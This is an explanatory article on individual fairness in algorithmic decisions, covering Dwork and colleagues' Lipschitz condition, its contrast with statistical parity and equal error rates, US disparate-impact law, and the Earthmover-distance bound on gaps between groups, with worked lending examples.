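# Individual fairness: treating similar people alike, and why it can fail groups whose features differ

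## What is individual fairness, and how does it differ from fairness between groups?

Individual fairness requires a decision rule to treat similar people similarly. Computer scientists apply it to the rules, many of them now learned from data, that banks use to grant loans, universities use to admit students and employers use to choose whom to interview. If two applicants are alike in the respects that matter for the decision, they should have much the same chance of success. Group fairness instead requires that groups, such as women and men or Black and white applicants, fare equally well on average, regardless of how the rule treats any particular pair of applicants.

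The idea behind individual fairness goes back at least to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, which traces quarrels over distribution to equals receiving unequal shares or unequals receiving equal ones. Aristotle wrote that everyone agrees shares should follow merit but disagrees about what merit is. Democrats looked to free status, oligarchs to wealth or noble birth, and supporters of aristocracy to excellence. Philosophers now call the maxim "treat like cases alike" the principle of formal equality. It settles nothing until someone specifies the respects in which cases must be alike, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) points out, and some critics dismiss it as empty for that reason.

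Two people ask the same bank for the same loan. Both earn about $40,000 a year, both have held their jobs for six years, and each has missed one credit card payment. One is Black and the other is white. If the bank lends only to the white applicant, most people will call that unfair after comparing just the two files, without any statistics about Black and white borrowers. But if the Black applicant earned $28,000, the bank could reply that the two cases are no longer alike, so it has no obligation to treat them alike.

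### Some terms

A classifier is a rule that turns what is known about a person into a prediction or a decision. For example, a program might sort loan applications into "will repay" and "will default". As Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) explain in *Classification*, many classifiers first compute a score, a single number that sums up how likely the outcome is, and then compare it with a threshold, the cut-off at which the decision changes. A bank might score applicants from 0 to 100, with higher scores for those more likely to repay, and lend to everyone who has 70 points or more.

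A protected attribute is a characteristic on which a decision must not discriminate. US law recognises race, sex, religion, disability and place of birth, among others. A protected group consists of people who share a value of that attribute and whom the fairness rule should protect, such as Black applicants when the concern is racial discrimination against them. Researchers sometimes consider attributes outside the legal list. *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (Kizilcec and Lee, 2020) describes a test of software that detects pupils' emotional states. The software's developers had used data mostly from urban schools, so the testers checked whether it worked as well for rural pupils.

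A proxy is a feature that carries information about the protected attribute. The standard example is a postcode, which predicts race fairly well because of segregated housing. Proxies are difficult to deal with because they often carry legitimate information too. A postcode is also correlated with wealth, which affects whether a borrower can repay.

### Three demands on a decision rule

The modern form of the demand to treat like cases alike comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. Their starting point was online advertising. The Wall Street Journal had reported that a credit card company used a tracking network to learn the likely income and shopping habits of visitors to its website, and chose which cards to show them on that basis. This raised the concern that the company might steer members of minorities towards worse offers. Dwork and colleagues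 proposed that someone, perhaps a regulator, should state openly how similar any two people are for the task at hand. The more similar two people are by this measure, the more similarly the classifier must treat them.

Statistical parity means that each group receives each outcome at the same rate. If a bank lends to 60% of its white applicants, it must also lend to 60% of its Black applicants. The group gap is the difference between the two rates.

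Other people care less about how many loans each group receives than about who suffers from the bank's mistakes. A bank can make a mistake by refusing someone who would have repaid, or by lending to someone who defaults. Equal error rates, also called equalized odds, require the bank to refuse the same share of each group's members who would repay, and to accept the same share of those who would default. This condition treats repayment as a measure of merit, so a group with more good borrowers may receive more loans.

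The table uses ten invented applicants, five from the majority and five from the protected group, to show how far these demands can diverge. It gives each person's score out of 100, whether the person would repay (which the bank cannot know in advance), and the bank's decision under three policies.

| Applicant | Group | Score | Would repay? | One cut-off: 70 for everyone | Equal approval: 70 for majority, 50 for protected | Equal errors: 80 for majority, 70 for protected |
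|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | majority | 90 | yes | lend | lend | lend |
| B | majority | 80 | yes | lend | lend | lend |
| C | majority | 70 | yes | lend | lend | refuse |
| D | majority | 60 | no | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| E | majority | 50 | yes | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| F | protected | 70 | yes | lend | lend | lend |
| G | protected | 60 | no | refuse | lend | refuse |
| H | protected | 50 | yes | refuse | lend | refuse |
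| J | protected | 40 | no | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| K | protected | 30 | no | refuse | refuse | refuse |

With one cut-off for everyone, people with the same score always get the same answer. C and F both receive loans, D and G are both refused, and so are E and H. If "similar" means "has the same score", the bank treats similar people alike. Under a stricter definition, the cut-off itself would be unfair, since applicants with 69 and 70 points are nearly identical and get opposite answers. Yet the bank lends to 60% of the majority and 20% of the protected group, a gap of 40 percentage points. It also refuses one in four of the majority's good borrowers but one in two of the protected group's.

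The bank can close the gap by lowering the cut-off for the protected group to 50. It then approves 60% of each group. But D and G, with 60 points each, now get different decisions, and so do E and H, with 50 each. The errors are still unequal, but in the opposite direction. The bank no longer refuses any good borrower in the protected group, and it lends to G, who will default.

Cut-offs of 80 and 70 give the two groups equal error rates. In each group, the bank refuses half of the good borrowers and lends to nobody who would default. However, it turns C away while lending to F, although the two have the same score and both would repay. The groups' approval rates also differ, at 40% and 20%.

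Unless the bank lends to everybody or to nobody, any single cut-off for all groups leaves both the approval rates and the error rates unequal. The same is usually true with real data. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, observe that statistical parity and equal error rates typically require rules that differ by group. Mendez and Kampik (2026), in *The AR Fairness Metamodel*, still list reconciling individual and group fairness as an open research problem.

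### What each demand leaves out

Statistical parity only compares the rates at which groups receive an outcome, so a rule can satisfy it while treating individuals badly. Dwork and colleagues mention firms whose auditors check that enough minority candidates get interviews. The firms take less care to invite the strongest of those candidates, who might compete for the job. A hostile employer could deliberately choose weak members of the group and later cite their poor results as a reason not to hire from it again.

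An employer can do similar damage through ignorance. Suppose the most talented students in the protected group's culture go into engineering, while those in the rest of the population go into finance. An employer that looks for finance students in both groups will miss the protected group's most talented students, even if it hires from each group at the same rate. Carey and Wu (2022) sum up the general weakness in *The Fairness Field Guide*: statistical measures protect only the "average" member of a group.

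There are still reasons to favor parity. Some of its supporters hold that all groups have an equal claim to the good in question. Checking parity also requires only a count of decisions by group, whereas checking for equal error rates requires records of who repaid a loan or did well in a job, which past prejudice may have distorted. If supervisors have underrated women for years, a hiring rule can have equal error rates for women and men, judged by the supervisors' ratings, and still be unjust to women.

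A further difficulty is that "equally accurate" has more than one meaning. A dispute over COMPAS made this widely known. COMPAS estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, and US officials use it in decisions on bail, sentencing and parole. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Yet a Black defendant and a white defendant with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, a property called predictive parity. Both findings were correct, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* recounts. Computer scientists then proved that an imperfect score generally cannot have both equal error rates and predictive parity when the groups reoffend at different rates.

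When two groups reoffend at different rates, a score can have the same error rates in both, yet its flags can be correct less often in one. Suppose a score flags 80% of the people who will reoffend and 20% of those who will not, in both groups. In a group of 1,000 where 500 will reoffend, it flags 400 people correctly and 100 wrongly, so 80% of its flags are correct. In a group of 1,000 where only 200 will reoffend, it flags 160 people correctly and another 160 wrongly, so half of its flags are correct. A flag is therefore much weaker evidence against a member of the second group.

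Individual fairness avoids these problems because it gives each person a claim of their own. F can point to C and demand the same answer, whatever the averages are. But someone has to decide who is similar to whom, which means choosing which characteristics to compare and how to combine them. Kizilcec and Lee say this difficulty is why most definitions in practical use compare groups.

### Two kinds of discrimination in US law

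American lawyers distinguish disparate treatment from disparate impact, a contrast similar but not identical to the one between individual and group fairness. Disparate treatment means deciding by the protected attribute, or by a stand-in chosen on purpose. An employer commits it by rejecting women because they are women, or by rejecting applicants from women's colleges in order to keep women out. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that, regardless of intent, harms one group much more than others without adequate justification. Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, describe disparate treatment as emphasizing the procedure and disparate impact as emphasizing the outcome.

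The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) gives the example of an employer who requires stockroom workers to be at least six feet tall. Applicants must first show that the rule puts women at a substantial disadvantage. In employment cases, the usual test is whether one group's selection rate is below 80% of the most successful group's. The employer may then defend the rule as necessary for the job, perhaps because workers have to reach the top shelves. The applicants can still win if they show that a less harmful alternative, such as providing step stools, would work as well.

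A large gap between groups can support a disparate impact claim, but a good enough reason can defeat it, so disparate impact is not the same as statistical parity. Federal agencies have recently backed away from this liability, though it remains part of the employment statute and the case law, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*.

The Supreme Court first accepted the theory in 1971, in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. The company, which ran a power plant in North Carolina, had kept Black employees out of certain departments. When the Civil Rights Act made that illegal in 1965, the company began requiring a high school diploma for transfers into them. The Court noted that 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with only 12% of Black men, a gap that Public Justice's *Disparate Impact* connects with the history of segregated schooling.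 The Court also found that the company's criteria were not significantly related to success in the job. It held that the law forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation."

When groups differ in relevant features, a rule based on those features can treat similar people alike and still leave the groups with very different outcomes. Griggs was an easy case in one respect, because the diploma had so little to do with the work. Suppose instead that the diploma had been a good guide to who could do the job. The rule would treat any two men with the same schooling alike, so no individual could complain if schooling were the measure of similarity. But it would also open the better departments to white men at nearly three times the rate of Black men. The same can happen in lending. Black Americans have on average less wealth and lower incomes than white Americans, so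 a classifier that predicts repayment from accurate financial records will tend to give them lower scores, even if it has no information about race.

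## How is "similar people, similar treatment" made precise?

Dwork and colleagues begin with a set of people, V, and a set of possible outcomes, A. V might be everyone who visits a bank's website, and A might be the credit cards the bank could show them. In the simplest case, A has only two members, such as "lend" and "refuse".

A decision rule M gives each person x a probability for each outcome. These probabilities are x's distribution over outcomes, written Mx. For example, a bank's rule might give one visitor a 70% chance of seeing a card with a low interest rate and a 30% chance of seeing one with a high rate. The bank then picks the card at random using those odds.

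The similarity measure, d, assigns a number d(x, y) to every pair of people. It is 0 if x and y are alike in every respect that matters for the task, and grows as they become less alike. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, two people at distance 1 may receive completely different treatment. The measure depends on the task. In the Quanta Magazine interview *How to Force Our Machines to Play Fair* (2016), Dwork contrasts advertisements for hair products, where treating people differently makes sense, with advertisements for financial products, where it is illegal.

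The distance from x to y is the same as the distance from y to x. Much of the mathematics also relies on the triangle inequality, which requires that the distance from x to z be no greater than the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z.

The last ingredient, D, measures how differently the rule treats two people by comparing their distributions over outcomes. The rule is individually fair if every pair of people satisfies

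D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y).

The difference in treatment of two people may not exceed the distance between them. This rule is called the Lipschitz condition, and according to *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026), it remains the canonical formulation of individual fairness. It never requires treating two people differently, and it does not determine which of them should do better.

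### Measuring the difference in treatment

The simplest choice for D is total variation distance. For each outcome, take the gap between the two people's chances, ignoring which is larger. Then add up the gaps and divide by two. For distributions P and Q,

D(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|,

where the sum runs over all the outcomes a in A. Suppose one visitor has a 50% chance of seeing a gold card, a 30% chance of a standard card and a 20% chance of no card. Another visitor's chances are 40%, 30% and 30%. The gaps are 0.1, 0 and 0.1, so the total variation distance is 0.1. Halving prevents double counting, since the 10 percentage points that the second visitor loses on the gold card reappear under "no card". With only two outcomes, as Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, note, the formula reduces to the difference between the two people's chances of the good outcome.

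In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher (2021) gives an example from college admissions. Two applicants went to the same high school and have similar grades and test scores. One comes from a less wealthy family, but the similarity measure ignores wealth, on the moral assumption that it should not affect admission. The distance between the applicants is therefore 0.01. The admissions model, which may have learned to favor wealthy families from past decisions, gives the wealthier applicant a score of 0.9 and the other 0.7. If these scores are chances of admission, the difference in treatment is 0.2, which is twenty times what the condition allows, so the model is unfair. To meet the condition, the model would have to give the applicants chances within one percentage point of each other, such as 0.9 and 0.89, or 0.7 for both.

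Total variation distance treats every gap of one percentage point alike, whether two people's chances are 1% and 2% or 50% and 51%. Dwork and colleagues also offer a relative measure, the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two people's chances of the same outcome. By this measure, chances of 1% and 2% differ by about 0.69, while chances of 50% and 51% differ by about 0.02. One advantage is that distances between people no longer have to fit a scale from 0 to 1.

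The relative measure also connects individual fairness with differential privacy, a method Dwork helped invent for publishing statistics without exposing anyone's data. Differential privacy requires that two databases that differ in one record give each possible answer with nearly the same probability. Individual fairness likewise requires that two similar people receive each possible outcome with nearly the same probability.

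### Why the rule involves chance

A single cut-off at 70 points breaks the condition, however carefully the bank computes the scores. Suppose the distance between two applicants is the difference between their scores divided by 20, up to a maximum of 1. Applicants with 69 and 70 points are only 0.05 apart, but the bank rejects one and accepts the other, so their treatment differs by 1.

If the bank doesn't use chance, it can hardly avoid giving everyone the same answer. Each applicant's probability of a loan is then either 0 or 1, so any two applicants receive either identical or opposite treatment. A lecture from Duke University's *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) proves that if every pair of people is less than 1 apart, the condition rules out opposite treatment, so everyone must get the same answer. This often holds even when some pairs are at distance 1. If the bank has applicants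 with every whole-number score from 60 to 90 points, each must get the same answer as the next, so all of them must get the same answer.

A random cut-off removes the jump. If the bank draws its cut-off from anywhere between 60 and 80, with all values equally likely, an applicant with 69 points has a 45% chance of a loan and an applicant with 70 points has a 50% chance. Each extra point adds 5 percentage points, which is exactly what the measure permits.

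Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, prove that a random cut-off also works when applicants can improve their own scores. Suppose the cut-off is fixed at 70 and nobody finds it worthwhile to earn more than five extra points. Everyone who starts at 65 or above will reach the cut-off, and nobody below 65 will try. The jump in outcomes has moved from 70 to 65. Effort now jumps there too, because a person who starts at 65 earns five points and a person who starts at 64.9 earns none. They show that a random cut-off smooths out both jumps, as long as the probability is not too concentrated in any narrow range of scores.

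Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) point out in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* that when decisions involve chance, the same person may get different answers on different occasions. Someone who can keep trying will also eventually profit from a mistake, since even a rule that is right 99% of the time will probably err within a few hundred attempts.

A simple remedy is to make one random draw and apply it to every applicant. If a bank makes a separate draw for each applicant, two identical applicants with a 50% chance each will get different answers half the time. With a single shared draw, they always get the same answer, and applicants with chances of 45% and 50% get different answers only 5% of the time. But sharing the draw makes the total number of loans hard to predict. If every applicant has a 50% chance, the bank will lend either to all of them or to none.

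Even a shared draw equalises only people's chances. If the random cut-off comes out at 70, an applicant with 69 points is refused while a nearly identical applicant gets the loan. Some critics prefer fixed cut-offs. Fleisher cites an objection by Johnson and Jordan that a strict requirement to treat like cases alike would forbid a minimum driving age.

Others think the lottery is fair in itself. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) takes up the philosopher John Broome's idea that when more people have a claim to something than can receive it, a lottery respects the claims of those who lose, because it gave them a chance. The argument suits college places better than loans, since a bank may be able to lend to everyone who would repay.

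### How the decision-maker chooses among fair rules

Many rules can satisfy the condition under the same similarity measure. Dwork and colleagues let the decision-maker, which they call the vendor, choose the one that suits it best. They assume the vendor cares only about its own interests and may be untrustworthy. So in their advertising example, the bank states what it wants, and a trusted party that holds the personal data, such as the advertising network, works out the rule.

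The bank states what it wants in the form of a loss function, L(x, a), the cost to the bank of giving outcome a to person x. A negative cost is a profit. The task is then to choose everybody's probabilities so as to

- minimise the average over all people x of Σ Mx(a) · L(x, a),
- subject to D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people x and y.

Each person's probabilities must also be at least 0 and add up to 1. This is a linear program, because the quantity to be minimized and the limits involve only sums of the unknown probabilities multiplied by fixed numbers. Computers can solve such problems efficiently. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, stress that fairness is a hard constraint, perhaps set by a regulator. The bank must meet it however much profit it loses.

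In an example small enough to solve by hand, a bank expects to earn $300 by lending to Ann, lose $100 by lending to Bob and lose $400 by lending to Carl. Refusing someone costs it nothing. The distance is 0.2 between Ann and Bob, 0.3 between Bob and Carl, and 0.5 between Ann and Carl.

With no fairness condition, the bank lends to Ann alone. That breaks the condition, because Ann's chance exceeds Bob's by 1 and the limit is 0.2. To find the best fair rule, start with everyone at 0% and raise Ann's chance:

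- Until Ann reaches 20%, Bob and Carl can stay at 0%. Each percentage point earns the bank $3.
- Between 20% and 50%, Bob's chance has to rise along with Ann's. Each percentage point earns $3 on Ann and costs $1 on Bob, for a net gain of $2.
- Above 50%, Carl's chance has to rise too, at a cost of $4 per point. Each further point now loses the bank $2.

So the bank gives Ann a 50% chance of a loan, Bob 30% and Carl 0%. Its expected profit falls from $300 to $120, and Ann's chance falls by half.

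Now suppose lending to Carl would cost the bank only $150. Each percentage point above 50% then earns $3 and costs $2.50, so the bank raises Ann's chance of a loan to 100%.

| Case | Ann | Bob | Carl | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness condition | 100% | 0% | 0% | $300 |
| Fair rule if Carl would cost $400 | 50% | 30% | 0% | $120 |
| Fair rule if Carl would cost $150 | 100% | 80% | 50% | $145 |

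The distances are the same in both fair rules, but Carl's chance of a loan rises from 0% to 50% because the bank's costs have changed. The similarity measure limits how much people's chances can differ, and the bank's interests determine each person's chance within those limits.

Real data can require a huge number of comparisons, since a million applicants form about 500 billion pairs. The program also covers only the people in it, but a bank that builds a rule from a sample of past applicants has to apply it to new ones. Rothblum and Yona show that a rule can satisfy the condition exactly on the sample and still violate it in the wider population. They propose a weaker requirement that does carry over, under which the rule may break the condition for a small share of pairs and differences in treatment may slightly exceed the distances. As a result, particular individuals, and even small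 groups, may lose their protection.

### Combining fair rules

If a rule is fair, later decisions are also fair if they use only the rule's outcomes and no other information about the people. For example, an advertising network might fairly sort visitors into categories, and a bank could then choose a card for each category.

Combining two fair rules is riskier because the result can be unfair. Dwork and Ilvento consider an employer and a grocery delivery service competing for one advertising slot on a website. Suppose two visitors are equally qualified for the job, so their distance for that task is 0, and the employer bids for each of them with a probability of 50%. The grocery service bids for the first visitor 80% of the time and the second 20%, which is fair because their shopping habits differ greatly. If the grocery service wins whenever both bid, the first visitor sees the job advertisement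 10% of the time (0.5 × 0.2) and the second sees it 40% of the time (0.5 × 0.8). Two equally qualified people therefore have very different chances of seeing the job advertisement, even though each advertiser bids fairly on its own.

Dwork and Ilvento propose that the website pick one advertiser at random, with the same odds for every visitor, before anyone bids. If each advertiser is equally likely to be picked, both visitors see the job advertisement 25% of the time. A regulator who tested only the employer's rule would miss the problem.

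### Why not simply equalise the groups' rates?

Statistical parity would have needed no similarity measure, but Dwork and colleagues rejected it as a definition of fairness because it allows abuses. For example, a hostile employer could satisfy it while choosing weak candidates from the protected group to discredit that group.

"Fairness Through Awareness" describes an abuse of statistical parity called the self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and each group includes ten outstanding candidates. If the employer interviews the ten outstanding men and the ten weakest women, both groups have a 10% interview rate, so parity holds.

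The Lipschitz condition forbids this if the measure places outstanding women close to outstanding men. The men's probability of an interview is 1 and the women's is 0, a difference of 1 between people who may be only 0.05 apart. Only comparisons between men and women reveal the problem. Among the women, an outstanding candidate and a weak one may be far apart, and the condition does not require the better candidate to do better.

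The same comparison also reveals unfairness when a less malicious employer chooses men carefully and women at random. Each woman, even an outstanding one, then has a 10% chance of an interview. Fleisher describes a college that does this with minority applicants, and notes that it would satisfy many group fairness criteria.

A recent lawsuit alleged something similar at the US bank Wells Fargo, which required managers to consider diverse candidates for certain jobs. According to HR Dive, the plaintiffs said that managers met the requirement by interviewing people who were not qualified, or for jobs they had already filled. Banking Dive reports that a judge approved an $85 million settlement in May 2026, in which Wells Fargo did not admit liability.

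A second abuse is subset targeting, which is possible because parity for a whole group does not guarantee parity for parts of it. Suppose an advertiser shows an advertisement to 10% of women and 10% of men, but chooses women who are likely to want the product and men who are very unlikely to. Nearly everyone who clicks will be a woman, so the advertiser can use the clicks to tell women from men even though it showed the advertisement to both groups at the same rate. The Lipschitz condition would require the advertiser to show the advertisement to men who want the product about as often as to women who want it, if the similarity measure treats them as similar.

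Dwork and colleagues give a more troubling variant, in which an advertiser must select HIV-positive people at the same rate as everyone else but wants to reach people with AIDS. It can satisfy parity by filling the whole HIV-positive quota with people who have AIDS. Dwork and colleagues leave open whether the Lipschitz condition, with a suitable measure of similarity, would hide such information better.

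### The catalogue of discriminatory practices

An appendix to the same paper informally lists the practices that Dwork and colleagues want to prevent. Whether the condition blocks a practice depends on what the similarity measure takes into account.

The most obvious case is explicit discrimination, where a bank checks applicants' race and gives one group worse terms. If the similarity measure ignores race, applicants with the same finances are at distance 0, so the bank must give them the same chance of each outcome.

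A bank can achieve nearly the same result without checking race if other data reveal it. Dwork and colleagues call this redundant encoding. For example, months of browsing history may reveal a person's sex or sexual orientation even after someone deletes both from the profile. The condition still helps because it applies to how the bank treats people, not to which data it consults. Two people at distance 0 must have the same chances even if their browsing histories differ.

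Redlining, the best-known example, means denying or limiting financial services to certain neighbourhoods, generally because the residents are poor or people of colour. Under individual fairness, a resident with a steady income could demand the same treatment as someone with the same income across town, but only if the similarity measure ignores their addresses. If the measure counts neighbourhood as a relevant difference, redlining can satisfy individual fairness.

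In reverse redlining, lenders seek out such areas instead of avoiding them. The FDIC, a US bank regulator, describes it as targeting borrowers or areas for less advantageous products. The resident would then complain that similar people elsewhere see better offers.

Dwork and colleagues also include a broader form of redlining, in which a business refuses to serve a segment of the population where the protected group is merely over-represented. If a group makes up 10% of the population but 30% of a discount store's customers, a bank that refuses those customers will affect the group disproportionately, although most of the people it refuses belong to other groups.

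The condition also prevents reverse tokenism, in which a bank deliberately refuses a well-qualified white applicant to protect itself from accusations of discrimination. Whenever it was accused of discriminating against a Black applicant, the bank could point out that it had also refused a white applicant who was obviously better qualified. The condition prevents this because that white applicant resembles other well-qualified white applicants. If the others have a 95% chance of a loan and are at distance 0.02 from the refused applicant, that person's chance must be at least 93%. To refuse one such applicant on purpose, the bank would have to turn away most of the others as well.

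Dwork and colleagues concede that the condition may not stop some of these practices when members of the protected group are far from everyone else under the chosen measure.

### Who supplies the similarity measure?

A bank that wrote its own similarity measure could make any rule pass by defining the distance between two people as the difference in how it already treats them. The lecture from Duke University makes the general point that every rule is fair under some measure.

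Dwork and colleagues expect the measure of similarity to come from outside, typically from a regulator or a proposal by a civil rights organisation. Ideally it would capture how similar people really are for the task. In practice they expect it to be society's best current approximation, which should be public and open to discussion and continual refinement. They point out that banks and colleges already use such measures, including credit scores and combinations of grades and test results, and they want those to be public too.

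Separating the measure from the rule has practical advantages. In *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018) note that a regulator could design the measure using information that the model's builders lack, such as applicants' race. But they also warn that a ready-made measure may reflect past discrimination. Credit scores, for example, look objective but may be biased, so the measure's designers might need help from sociologists, legal scholars and specialists in the field.

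Dwork and colleagues call justifying the similarity measure one of the most challenging parts of their framework. Five years later, Dwork told Quanta Magazine that fairness was a much harder problem than privacy, because the measure has to capture the fact that an admissions officer may find two very different students equally desirable. She doubted that people could agree on who should be treated similarly to whom. She did not expect any measure to be right at first, so she wanted the public to be able to see and debate it.

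## How can a rule that harms a group still pass the test?

The Lipschitz condition protects people by requiring that they be treated similarly to others who are like them. If most members of a protected group differ from most other people in the features that the similarity measure counts, few people outside the group are like them. A rule can then treat the group far worse than everyone else and still satisfy the condition. Dwork and colleagues saw this problem in their own definition and illustrated it with a loan market.

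### Two clusters of borrowers

A hypothetical population has 1,000 people, 100 of whom belong to the protected group. The similarity measure is based on something like credit scores and sorts everyone into two clusters.

| | Protected group | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low credit | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| High credit | 10 | 810 | 820 |

Two people in the same cluster are at distance 0, and two people in different clusters are at distance 1. Suppose the bank approves 10% of the low-credit cluster and 90% of the high-credit cluster, choosing at random within each.

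This satisfies the condition because everyone in a cluster has the same chance of approval, and the chances in the two clusters differ by 0.8, less than the difference of 1 that the measure allows. Yet the bank approves only 18 of the 100 people in the protected group, nine from each cluster. It approves 738 of the other 900, or 82%, a gap of 64 percentage points between the groups.

Nobody has grounds to complain under the condition. A low-credit member of the protected group has the same 10% chance as each of the 90 low-credit people outside the group. If that person compares themselves with a high-credit applicant, the bank can reply that the two are at distance 1.

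Dwork and colleagues grant that such a rule can seem fair, because people who are better able to repay get the better offer. But a distance of 1 permits any difference in treatment, even if the clusters' repayment rates are much closer than that. Suppose 90% of the high-credit cluster and 50% of the low-credit cluster would repay. On average, the bank would then turn away 77% of the protected group's good borrowers and only 15% of everyone else's.

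A bank could also use the clusters to do harm on purpose. In Dwork and colleagues' example, an ordinary bank shows the low-credit cluster a loan with worse terms. A bank that wants to avoid the protected group could instead show all 180 low-credit people a message hostile enough to drive them away. If they all leave, the bank loses 90% of the protected group and 10% of everyone else. The protected group's share of its potential customers falls from 10% to about 1.2%. Half of the people who saw the message were outside the group, so the bank can deny that it singled the group out.

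An auditor could easily miss this. Only high-credit people remain to apply, and the bank approves 90% of them in both groups, so its approval records show statistical parity. To find the gap, the auditor would have to start from everyone who saw the bank's advertising.

### The largest gap that the condition permits

The bank could widen the gap by approving nobody in the low-credit cluster and everybody in the high-credit one. It would then lend to 10% of the protected group and 90% of everyone else, a gap of 80 points. Dwork and colleagues prove that no rule satisfying the condition can produce a larger gap in this example. Their theorem also gives the largest possible gap for other similarity measures.

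The limit is the Earthmover distance between the two groups, also called the Wasserstein distance. If we picture each group as a pile of earth of the same total weight, heaped up wherever its members are, this distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other. Work here means the amount of earth moved times the distance it is carried.

In the loan example, the protected group's pile has 90% of its earth at low credit and 10% at high credit, while the other pile has 10% at low credit and 90% at high credit. Turning one pile into the other requires moving at least 80% of the earth a distance of 1, so the Earthmover distance is 0.8.

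In general, let S(x) be the share of the protected group at x and T(y) the share of the other group at y. A plan h moves an amount h(x, y) from x to y. Then

d_EM(S, T) = min Σ h(x, y) · d(x, y),

where the minimum runs over all plans that use up the first pile and build the second. The theorem applies when d is a metric, which means among other things that it obeys the triangle inequality, and never exceeds 1. If total variation distance measures the difference in treatment, then

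largest permitted group gap = d_EM(S, T).

The proof has two halves. One shows that the gap cannot exceed the Earthmover distance. Match each of the 100 members of the protected group with nine people outside it, so that all 900 have a partner. The group gap equals the average difference in chances across these 900 pairs, because each member of a group appears as often as any other. Within a pair, the condition limits the difference in chances to the distance between the two people. The gap therefore cannot exceed the average distance across the pairs. In symbols, if p(x) is the chance of a loan for a person at x,

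gap = Σ h(x, y) · [p(x) − p(y)] ≤ Σ h(x, y) · d(x, y).

This holds for every way of matching people, including the one that gives the smallest average distance, called the Earthmover distance. In the loan example, the best matching pairs ten of the group's low-credit members with the 90 low-credit outsiders, and its ten high-credit members with 90 high-credit outsiders. Those 180 pairs are at distance 0. The group's other 80 members, who all have low credit, are matched with the remaining 720 outsiders, who all have high credit. These 720 of the 900 pairs are at distance 1, so the average distance is 0.8.

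The other half of the proof shows that some permitted rule reaches the limit. It uses duality, a property of linear programs that pairs a minimisation problem with a maximisation problem that has the same answer. Here, the minimisation problem is to find the plan that moves the earth with the least work. The matching maximisation problem is to give every person a number so that the groups' averages differ as much as possible, while no two people's numbers differ by more than the distance between them.

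To turn these numbers into a decision rule, we shift them so that they can serve as probabilities. Subtracting the smallest number from all of them makes the lowest 0 without changing the differences between them. No two people are more than 1 apart, so the highest number is then at most 1. In the loan example, the numbers are 0 for low credit and 1 for high credit, so the worst permitted rule approves only the high-credit cluster.

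Both assumptions about the measure are necessary. If it put the clusters at distance 3, the Earthmover distance would be 2.4, but a gap can never exceed 1. Without the triangle inequality, the direct distance between two people could also overstate the possible gap between their chances. Suppose Ann is 0.2 from Bob and Bob is 0.3 from Carl, but the measure puts Ann at distance 1 from Carl. Ann's chance must be within 0.2 of Bob's, and Bob's within 0.3 of Carl's, so Ann's and Carl's chances can differ by at most 0.5.

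The limit also holds when there are more than two outcomes, such as several credit cards. If the bank uses the relative measure of treatment, which compares ratios of chances, the gap still cannot exceed the Earthmover distance. Dwork and colleagues leave open whether an exact formula exists for that case.

### Why correlated features weaken the protection

The Earthmover distance grows as the features that the measure counts reveal more about group membership. Suppose the low-credit cluster always has 180 people, but the number from the protected group varies. The last column of the table shows how often someone could correctly guess a person's group from their cluster alone, if the person was equally likely to come from either group.

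| Protected group's members with low credit | Others with low credit | Largest permitted gap | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 100 | 162 of 900 | 0 points | 50% |
| 50 of 100 | 130 of 900 | 36 points | 68% |
| 90 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 80 points | 90% |
| 100 of 100 | 80 of 900 | 91 points | 96% |

When credit doesn't help predict group membership, every rule that satisfies the condition also has statistical parity. The condition permits nearly any gap between the groups when credit is almost as informative as the protected attribute itself. With clusters at distance 1, the largest permitted gap is exactly twice the amount by which the accuracy of guessing membership from credit exceeds 50%.

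A rule can pass the test and still produce a large gap even when the groups' scores overlap. Suppose applicants' scores run from 50 to 70, each point adds 0.05 to the distance, and the protected group's scores are distributed like everyone else's but six points lower. The Earthmover distance between the groups is 6 × 0.05 = 0.3, so the test allows a gap of up to 30 percentage points. A bank that picks its cut-off at random between 50 and 70 would produce that full gap, although it treats any two people with the same score alike.

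A regulator could lower the limit by shrinking the distances. If the two credit clusters were only 0.5 apart, the largest allowed gap would fall from 80 points to 40. But to approve 90% of the high-credit cluster, the bank would have to approve at least 40% of the low-credit one, and it would lose money on those who default.

The gap in this example is always 0.8 times the difference between the clusters' chances, so the bank can remove it entirely only by giving both clusters the same chance. Dwork and colleagues object that treating everyone identically ignores what the bank wants. Their remedy is to relax the condition between the groups, which requires using the protected attribute openly.

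Xu and Strohmer (2024) point out in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* that individual and group fairness both hold whenever everyone gets the same chance. Some accounts of the theorem therefore overstate this conflict. For example, Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) write in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* that the two cannot both hold when the groups' features are very different.

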